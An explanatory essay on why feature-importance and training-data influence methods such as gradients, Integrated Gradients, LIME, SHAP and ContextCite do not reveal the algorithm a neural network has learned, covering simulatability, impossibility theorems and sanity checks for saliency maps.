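# Why feature-importance and training-data influence methods fall short of algorithm-level understanding of a model

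## What does it mean to know the algorithm a model has learned?

Feature-importance methods and training-data influence methods both explain a machine-learning model's output after training. A feature-importance method scores how much each part of an input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) contributed to one output. A training-data influence method scores each training example instead. People use these methods mostly for neural networks, because a network's rules aren't written by hand and so can't be looked up.

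A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, encoded as numbers, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The last layer produces the output. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights w determine the function f(x; w), and anyone who has them can calculate the output for any input x.

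Every part of that calculation can be inspected, but Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) observe in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* that a network's decision process remains hard to understand even with a complete mathematical specification.

### Function, procedure and implementation

A function specifies which output goes with each input, but not how to compute that output. For example, a list of numbers can be sorted in different ways. Insertion sort takes the next number and slides it into its place among the numbers already in order, the way most people arrange a hand of cards. Selection sort searches the unsorted numbers for the smallest and swaps it to the front of the unsorted part. Here is how each one sorts the list 5, 2, 4, 1, 3.

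| After step | Insertion sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 4, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Selection sort and insertion sort produce the same finished list for every input, so someone who sees only inputs and finished lists can't tell which one is running. The half-finished lists differ, however. After step 2, selection sort has put the two smallest numbers at the front, while insertion sort has put the first three numbers of the original list in order. The two procedures also do different amounts of work. On a thousand numbers that are already in order, insertion sort makes 999 comparisons and selection sort makes 499,500.

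The usual terms for levels of understanding come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. He explained them using a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why that is the right thing to do. A cash register adds, and Marr derived this from four things shoppers expect of a bill, which together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase.

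The algorithmic level covers how the cash register represents numbers and the steps it follows to add them. With decimal numerals, the register adds the rightmost digits first and carries. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors, and Marr mentions a wooden Tinkertoy machine that ran a standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

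Knowing a device's algorithm means knowing both the steps it performs and what its internal symbols stand for. Representation matters because each way of writing the same information makes some facts easy to read off and others hard. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and multiplication is much easier in the first two than in the third.

The three levels constrain one another only loosely, so behaviour is weak evidence about the algorithm. It is still some evidence, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when they reach their limits or lack information they need. For example, Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception counted against the first and suggested that the second was roughly right, while the account of what the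 brain was computing stayed the same.

Cognitive scientists have applied the scheme to language models, which are trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes what can be predicted from this alone. For example, a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness should be irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues tested this on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by having it count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, a number that appears less often in writing. The prediction was correct, and making it didn't require knowing the steps GPT-4 uses to count.

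The middle level is harder to apply. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a trivial answer is always available, in which the representations are the lists of numbers inside the network and the algorithm is the calculation from the first layer to the last. This is true of every network and doesn't explain what the numbers mean. A useful algorithm-level account has to describe the intermediate quantities a model computes and the steps that turn input into output.

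Two toy networks show the difference. Both take two numbers, a and b, and return the larger.

- The first has one inner unit, which computes max(0, a − b). The output is b plus that unit.
- The second has two inner units, max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). The output is half the sum of a, b and both units.

For the inputs 7 and 4, the first network subtracts 4 from 7 and adds the difference, 3, to 4. The second calculates the midpoint, 5.5, and adds half the difference, 1.5. Both return 7, and their outputs match for every other pair of inputs, but a correct description of one network's algorithm would be wrong for the other. Anyone can work out the algorithm by inspecting the weights when there are only a handful, but nobody can when there are billions.

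Knowing how engineers designed a network is not enough to know the algorithm it has learned. Zhang and colleagues distinguish generic algorithmic interpretability, which applies to every network of a given design whatever its weights, from specific algorithmic interpretability, which depends on a particular network's weights. Engineers can build a network whose layers mirror the steps of a known algorithm, but ordinary training may then move the weights to values with no clear relation to that algorithm. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues start from weights that exactly carry out a known procedure, in their case one for recognising textures in images, and limit how far training can move them, so the original interpretation still roughly holds. This method is for building new networks and offers little help with a network that somebody else trained from random starting weights.

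Researchers disagree about where the algorithm ends and the implementation begins. A circuit is a part of a network, including its connections, that researchers say carries out one identifiable computation. Ku and colleagues classify circuits as implementation, whereas Davies and Khakzar count the search for circuits as the study of algorithms. Ku and colleagues concede that the distinction is unclear in neural networks.

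Researchers who studied networks trained on modular addition (addition as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2) disagreed about how universal the networks' solutions were. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to comparisons that mixed up levels of abstraction. It presents a single solution common to the networks, which it calls an abstract algorithm but places at Marr's computational level.

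Mechanistic interpretability studies such questions. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". This matters less than it might seem for judging importance and influence scores, because the dispute over them mostly concerns the boundary between a network's outputs and its inner steps, which is much clearer than the boundary between algorithm and implementation.

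### Which parts of the input, and which training examples

An importance score measures how much one part of a particular input mattered to the model's output. The scores for all the parts make up an importance map, which software often displays as highlights over a picture or a sentence. If a model turns down a loan application, the map might give a high score to the applicant's debts and a score near zero to their postcode. Some methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Another, LIME, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Lipton (2016) cautioned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that pixel-based maps are only local explanations, since changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

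An influence score estimates how much a training example affected a model's output. The most direct way to measure this is to retrain the model without the example and see how the output changes, which is called the example's leave-one-out effect. Retraining for every example in a large training set would take far too much computing, so influence methods estimate the effect instead. Lipton describes an older practice of showing people the training examples closest to an input in the model's internal representation. This differs from measuring influence, because removing an example that closely resembles the input can still change the output very little.

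Researchers tend to classify such methods by purpose. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say that explaining a system's outputs answers a "why" question, while understanding its internal workings answers a "how" question. They list feature importance as an example of the first. Davies and Khakzar compare importance methods to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained conduct through stimulus and response without reference to mental states. They still regard the study of outputs as complementary to the study of mechanisms, since in a field like healthcare people need to know why a model gave the output it did. But a method's purpose does not determine how much it reveals about the model's procedure. An answer to "why this output?" might reveal a lot or very little, and finding out takes some kind of test.

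### Prediction as a test of understanding

The most common test of an explanation is whether people who have studied it can predict what the model will do. Researchers call this simulatability, a term whose meaning has changed over time.

Lipton was responding to researchers who routinely called models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished two possible meanings. Transparency means understanding how the model works. Post-hoc explanation extracts useful information from a trained model but may not show how it works. He classed both importance maps and explanation by similar examples as post-hoc. He warned that such explanations can be plausible but misleading, just as an admissions office may attribute its choices to applicants' "leadership" when the real pattern is discrimination.

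Lipton's strictest form of transparency was simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Whether a model meets this standard depends more on its size than its type. A deep enough decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, is less transparent by this standard than a compact neural network, despite decision trees' reputation for clarity. Lipton also listed decomposability, where every part of a model has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training algorithm (for example, whether one can prove that training always reaches the same solution), not any algorithm the finished model carries out.

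*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) turned simulation into an experiment on people. In the forward task, a person is given an explanation and an input and must state the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the counterfactual task, the person is also given the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different, desired output. This requirement is looser than Lipton's because participants only have to reach the right answer about the model, not work through its calculation.

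Hase and Bansal (2020) gave both tasks their current form in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They noticed that the forward task is often trivial because many explanations reveal the answer. A LIME explanation, for instance, can include the model's predicted probability. So they had people study explained examples and then predict the model's outputs on different inputs. They also changed the counterfactual task so that people see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of that input. They chose this design because it is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits. As a control, they measured how well the same people predicted after seeing the examples without explanations.

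This kind of prediction test has two forms. In forward prediction, a person predicts the model's output on a new input. In counterfactual prediction, the person sees the model's output and an explanation for one input, then predicts the output on an altered version of it. Suppose a model rates the sentence "a slow but touching film" as positive and the importance map highlights "touching". In a counterfactual test, the person might then predict how the model rates "a slow but tedious film". Both tests are still used for language models, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the counterfactual one.

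Hase and Bansal value simulatability because they think it indicates that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. How much understanding it indicates depends on what the person can do. Barnett's forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* begins with the problem that no model that outperforms people can meet Lipton's definition, which requires a person to reproduce the model's decisions in reasonable time. The definition would rule out Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing method that tries many possible continuations and favours the moves that tend to turn out well, even though a person can learn how it works in an afternoon.

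Barnett therefore distinguishes two kinds of simulatability. A model has decision simulatability if a person can step through its procedure and arrive at the same output for any input. It has theory simulatability if a person can study it for a few hours, lose access to all the material, and then operate it with a pen and a blank sheet of paper, however long that takes. Tree search has theory simulatability, but a large network does not, because nobody can memorise its weights, and without them a person would have to know how the network makes decisions.

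Commenters on the post challenged this test. One argued that a person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any algorithm, so the real distinction is compressibility, meaning whether a short description of the model exists. Another noted that a decision tree too large to memorise fails the test just as a network does, and Barnett agreed. A further objection was that someone who knew the training data and method could rebuild the network on paper. Barnett replied that this person would understand the training process but not the model. He also allowed that "practically simulatable" might be a better name, and said he had never intended a precise definition.

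These objections leave the boundary vague, but we can still require a theory of a model to be short enough to remember and complete enough to run. Predicting outputs requires less. Anyone can predict what a sorting program will return for a new list, but most people who do so could not say whether it uses insertion sort or selection sort. Importance scores and influence scores are certainly short enough to remember. Does either kind describe the procedure that a network carries out, and how would one check?

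## How is the importance of a word or pixel calculated?

Feature-importance methods score the parts x₁ to x_d of an input x to a trained model f, which outputs a number such as the probability of the label "positive". Each method changes the input in its own way and compares the outputs, so two methods can give different scores for the same output. A simple example is the model f(x) = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Some methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of content. In this example, the baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

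### Small changes and deletions

The simplest score is the gradient:

∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient for part i is the rate at which the output changes when part i changes slightly and everything else stays the same. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to highlight the areas of a photograph that count towards a particular label. The calculation takes only one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to adjust the weights. For the product x₁x₂, the gradient for x₁ is x₂ and the gradient for x₂ is x₁, so the scores are (1, 1) when both inputs are 1.

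Gradients miss an input's importance where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output depends only on x.

Occlusion deletes a part and measures the change:

f(x) − f(x with part i replaced by a reference value)

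*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) measured importance by covering portions of an image and recording how the classifier's output changed. A part's score is the drop in output when that part alone is removed, so scoring each part requires one extra run of the model. If a model multiplies two inputs that both equal 1, setting either to 0 brings the output to 0, so each input scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the original output. Redundant parts cause the opposite problem. If a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough for a positive rating, deleting one changes nothing, so both score zero.

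Deletion also produces unusual inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may drop only because the network never saw anything like the altered image in training.

### Integrated Gradients

To get around flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues take the gradient at many inputs instead of one. They move in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, as if a picture were fading in from black, and accumulate the gradients on the way:

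IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The score is part i's share of the difference between the outputs at the baseline and the input. For the function that levels off, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full rise. For the product, the path runs through (α, α), where the gradient for each input is α. This averages 0.5 along the path, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

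In practice, a computer adds up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5% of the exact value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

Changing the baseline can change the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, reworks the product with the baseline (1, 0). Only x₂ changes along that path, so the scores become (0, 1). Neither set of scores is wrong, because the first compares the input with (0, 0) and the second with (1, 0). For images, the usual baseline is all black. A black pixel then always scores zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the model is responding to the darkness. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the numbers that encode each word with zeros, which don't correspond to any real text.

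### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with random parts deleted, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
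4. Fit a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs, using only a few of the parts.

The fitted sum is g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, where zᵢ is 1 if the copy contains part i and 0 if it doesn't. LIME chooses the coefficients to minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where π(z) is the weight of a copy and Ω(g) is a penalty for using too many parts. Each coefficient is an importance score. It measures how much the part's presence adds in the simple formula that best imitates the model near this input.

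The product has four possible copies, and only the original, with nothing deleted, has an output of 1. If all four have equal weight, the best fit gives each input a score of 0.5, but it predicts 0.75 for the original instead of 1. If the original has weight 1, the copies with one deletion have weight 0.5 and the empty copy has weight 0.1, each input scores 0.8. LIME's scores for the product therefore depend on how quickly the weights shrink, which the user decides.

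LIME can still expose a classifier's reliance on a bad shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held out from training. The highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. We can tell from this, without knowing the classifier's algorithm, that it won't work well elsewhere.

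This method requires many runs of the model, which can take a long time. With 5,000 copies, an explanation took under 3 seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but explaining one output of a large image network took about 10 minutes.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were a matter of rough judgement. They turned to game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to divide a payoff among cooperating players. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for what the group gains when they arrive. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of arrival. With the parts of an input as players, the formula is

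φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of parts that leaves out part i. Here v(S) is the model's output when only the parts in S are present, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the parts in which exactly those in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee call their version SHAP.

The two inputs to the product can be added in either order. If x₁ is added first, it contributes 0 because x₂ is still 0, and x₂ then contributes 1. In the other order, x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 0. Each input's average contribution is 0.5.

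Most models can't run on part of an input, so someone has to decide what the model's output is when a part is missing. One option is to fill the gaps with values from other examples, but this can create impossible inputs, such as a loan applicant aged 19 with thirty years of employment. The other is to average the model's output over only realistic inputs that match the parts present, but then a part the model ignores can be given credit because it is correlated with a part the model uses. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which option to use, and recommend that anyone publishing Shapley values state which version they calculated.

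Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of parts. That is over a million subsets for 20 parts, so users estimate the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee's main shortcut, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with different weights. A copy that keeps k of the d parts gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from d. They proved that the fit then returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every possible copy. The weight is infinite for the complete and the empty copy, which forces the fitted sum to match the model on both.

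Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on the product but can differ on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one along the whole path, while Shapley values give each number 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

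### Completeness and linearity

| Method | Scores for x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1) | Total | What each score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | 2 | Effect of a slight change, per unit |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | 2 | Loss from deleting this part alone |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | Share of the change along a path from the baseline |
| LIME | (0.5, 0.5) to nearly (1, 1) | 1 to nearly 2 | Coefficient in a local imitation of the model |
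| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | Average gain when parts arrive in random order |

A method is complete if its scores always add up to the output minus the baseline output:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are complete, unlike the gradient and occlusion, as their totals for the product show. Completeness makes scores easy to read as shares of a total, but it doesn't determine how to split the total when parts work together. The product's output requires both inputs, so splitting it evenly between them is a convention. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that instead score pairs of words, so that a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence can receive credit together.

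Linearity has two definitions. For Sundararajan and colleagues, it means that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, who prove limits on what complete and linear methods can reveal, use a definition about separate parts. Suppose the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one part:

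f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

Suppose a model is a sum of functions fᵢ, each depending only on part i of the input. A method is linear, in the sense used here, if part i's score is the one it would get from fᵢ alone. For example, if the model is 3x₁ + x₂², the input is (1, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0), a method that is both complete and linear must give x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 4. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

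Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output for every input must get identical scores. They want this because training can settle on different weights for the same function, and they think that difference shouldn't affect the scores. All five methods in the table use only the function's values or gradients, so they give identical scores to the two toy networks that return the larger of two numbers by different procedures. These scores therefore can't be used to tell the two algorithms apart. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

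### Attention weights

The attention weights in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can look like ready-made importance scores. At each layer, a transformer updates its representation of a word by mixing in information from other words, and attention weights set the proportions. If a model rating the review "the film was dull" puts most of its weight on "dull", a reader might conclude that "dull" determined the rating.

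Critics showed that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same output, so it is hard to treat any one set as the reason for that output. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended a weaker reading, in which attention is one plausible explanation among several. Sarpong and Commey, who review the exchange, partly side with the critics and call attention alone "not enough". Information also reaches the output by routes other than attention, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out for an older kind of network with a separate memory. In a transformer, each position holds a mixture of several words after the first layer, so a large weight on the position of "dull" in a later layer may draw in information from elsewhere in the sentence. Attention rollout tries to correct for this by multiplying the weights of successive layers together.

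### Scoring the text behind a language model's answer

These methods are harder to apply to a language model because its output is text rather than a number and its input may run to thousands of words. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) addresses both problems with a system called MExGen. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen explains the average log probability of the words in the original answer. If a company provides only the text, MExGen deletes part of the input, generates a new answer and measures how similar it is to the original. Some of these similarity measures produced importance scores close to those based on probabilities.

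To limit computation, MExGen scores whole sentences first and then divides only the important ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME uses, for example, ten altered copies per part, while standard LIME uses thousands in total. Its version of Shapley values considers only combinations of neighbouring parts. In tests on summarising and question answering, MExGen identified the parts that mattered most to the output more often than two existing tools, PartitionSHAP and the Captum software library's version of LIME.

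*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores the documents, paragraphs or sentences a language model was given when it answered. It deletes random sets of sentences, records how probable the original answer remains, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Unlike LIME, it gives every altered copy of the text the same weight. Answers usually depended on only a few sentences, so a fitting method that favours sums with few terms needs little data. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 altered copies were enough, whereas deleting each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs. Two sentences mattered, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of their separate effects. A weighted sum fits effects that add in this way much better than it fits effects that multiply.

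ContextCite's scores measure how much each source sentence led the model to make a statement, whether or not the sentence supports that statement. If the model bases a statement on a misreading of a sentence, that sentence should still score highly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues check the scores by deleting the top-ranked sentences, and by testing whether the scores correctly rank the effects of deleting random sets of sentences. They report that ContextCite is effective on both measures for two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini.

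Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids these repeated runs but needs access to the model's internals. It passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer so that the total stays the same. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions for transformers skipped some of the network's main components. A newer version, AttnLRP, takes a single modified backward pass, according to *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026). Relevance scores depend on how a network is built, and Sundararajan and colleagues found two networks that give the same output for every input but receive different scores. The different scores show that the networks are built differently, but not which steps either one performs.

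*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested several methods on biographies and found that a language model can often write a plausible version of a sentence from memory after the supporting text is deleted. A small drop in a deletion test therefore doesn't prove that a method chose the wrong sentences.

The size of the parts also affects how useful the scores are. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a language model predicted how three other models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, would answer new questions about a passage. Showing it which sentence MExGen ranked highest for an earlier answer raised its accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, while showing it the top-ranked word changed its accuracy by about one point at most.

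## Can two models share an importance map and still behave differently?

They can, and functions of two inputs are enough to show it. Suppose a film review contains two telling words. Let x₁ be 1 if the first word is present and 0 if it is deleted, and define x₂ the same way for the second word. The table lists five possible models with their Shapley values for the full review, (1, 1), measured against the baseline (0, 0).

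| Model | Formula | Scores at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | x₁x₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| OR | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| XOR | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

AND outputs 1 only if both words are present, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and the mean adds 0.5 for each word present. Someone who knows only that the output is 1 and that each word scores 0.5 can't tell which of the three models produced it, so they can't predict what happens when the second word is deleted. The scores match because Shapley values average what a word adds to the output over every order in which the words could be added. A word adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second in OR, 0 and then 1 in AND, and 0.5 either way in the mean. Integrated Gradients gives the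 same scores as Shapley values for all five models.

XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of the two words is present. Deleting either word from the full review changes the output from 0 to 1, yet both words score zero, as they would in a model whose output never changes. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a part of the input doesn't matter. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials which concluded from near-zero Shapley values that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. That conclusion may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the scores.

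The gradient and occlusion do distinguish AND, OR and the mean, giving them scores of (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) respectively. But both methods give OR the same scores as a model that always outputs 1.

### When scores are no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem extends well beyond toy functions. Their theorem considers someone who has an importance map for one input and wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved up or down by at most δ. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would help.

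They treat this as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for deciding between two claims. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves in one way near the input, for instance that the chance of approval rises with income. The alternative is that it behaves in some other way, for instance that the chance falls. The person follows a rule that takes the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

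- Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, for whichever model satisfying it gives the rule the most trouble.
- Sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting the null hypothesis, for whichever model satisfying the alternative gives the rule the most trouble.

A perfect rule has 1 for both. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always rejecting gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Any rule that ignores the scores and rejects with a fixed probability has a total of exactly 1. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its scores,

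specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

This covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, so no way of reading their scores comes with a guarantee of doing better than ignoring them.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for features with more than a few distinct values. A word that is either present or deleted has only two, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly, but the five models above show that the difficulty arises there too. The second assumption is that the person can't rule out models that have either behaviour near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions. If the person knew the model was a plain weighted sum, they could work out its behaviour exactly from the scores.

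The proof shows that any local behaviour can occur with any score by constructing a model that is a sum of functions, one for each feature. Linearity makes the score of feature j depend only on its own function fⱼ, and completeness makes that score equal to fⱼ at the input minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. The behaviour near the input fixes the value of fⱼ there but leaves fⱼ free further away, so changing its slope away from the input can give the baseline average, and therefore the score, any value.

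In a one-feature example, the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then equals 2 − x from 0.9 to 1.1. Both models output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in x from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. If a rule rejects the null hypothesis with probability p when it receives a score of 1, it does so for both models. Its specificity is then at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, so the two sum to at most 1.

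Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases, which matters because training might rarely produce a worst case like model B. They consider the functions axⁿ − x at the input x = 1, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a range of baselines, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the function's slope at least a quarter of the time.

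They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wine origins, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone, and three were sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 test inputs. For each feature, they raised and lowered its value by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether someone could tell from the scores if raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

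SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Three simpler methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets. These were the gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On images, every method was close to guessing. But the image experiments treated single pixels as features, while people usually read a map by its regions. Testing whether a map picks out the right object is a separate task that requires knowing which object is right.

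### Tests with a known answer

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases everything it learned, so a map of what it learned ought to change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) tested this by randomising the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and comparing the maps before and after. It also compared maps from normally trained networks with maps from networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

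Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map after the weights were randomised. Its maps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using any model. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that this is easy to miss because edges naturally catch people's attention, so a map that traces them looks sensible whether or not it has anything to do with the model.

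The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how one compared the maps. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers in a photograph classifier, the shape of a bird was still visible in the map. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and when the comparison included signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to an earlier version of the work, attributed the method's apparent failure to ignoring the signs and including black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit. Those pixels always score zero against a black baseline, so any two maps of the same digit agree on most of the image. Sundararajan and Taly accepted that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and that more work was needed on how viewers interpret the pictures.

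Other critics questioned the test itself. If an image shows a single digit on a black background, a random network's map may highlight the digit too, because the image contains nothing else. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the correct map was known and differed from the map a random network would produce. They added shapes to images of digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy. They also joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one of two groups. In the examples they show, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label. This is a success for importance maps, including those from Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the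 original test.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that maps of pure noise do very well on the randomisation test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. It also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whether the upper layers are trained or random, so an accurate map should leave it blank in both cases. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient and Integrated Gradients on the randomisation test, but clearly better when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured how the output changed.

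Researchers have since modified the test and continue to use it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a version that averages the results over noisy copies of each input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticism and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. It found that one method, SplitLRP, produced almost identical maps after the last three layers were randomised. Such a result is a good reason to investigate a method further. Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the weights in some way.

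### Planted triggers and unsuspected shortcuts

Experimenters can also test maps against a known answer by training an image classifier to give a particular label whenever a small pattern, called a trigger, appears in the picture. The right map for such a picture should highlight the trigger. In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues ran this test on 16 methods from the Captum library and measured, pixel by pixel, how far each map was from the trigger's true location. Most methods usually beat an edge detector. Only occlusion consistently beat a blank map, and the other 15 methods almost never beat one.

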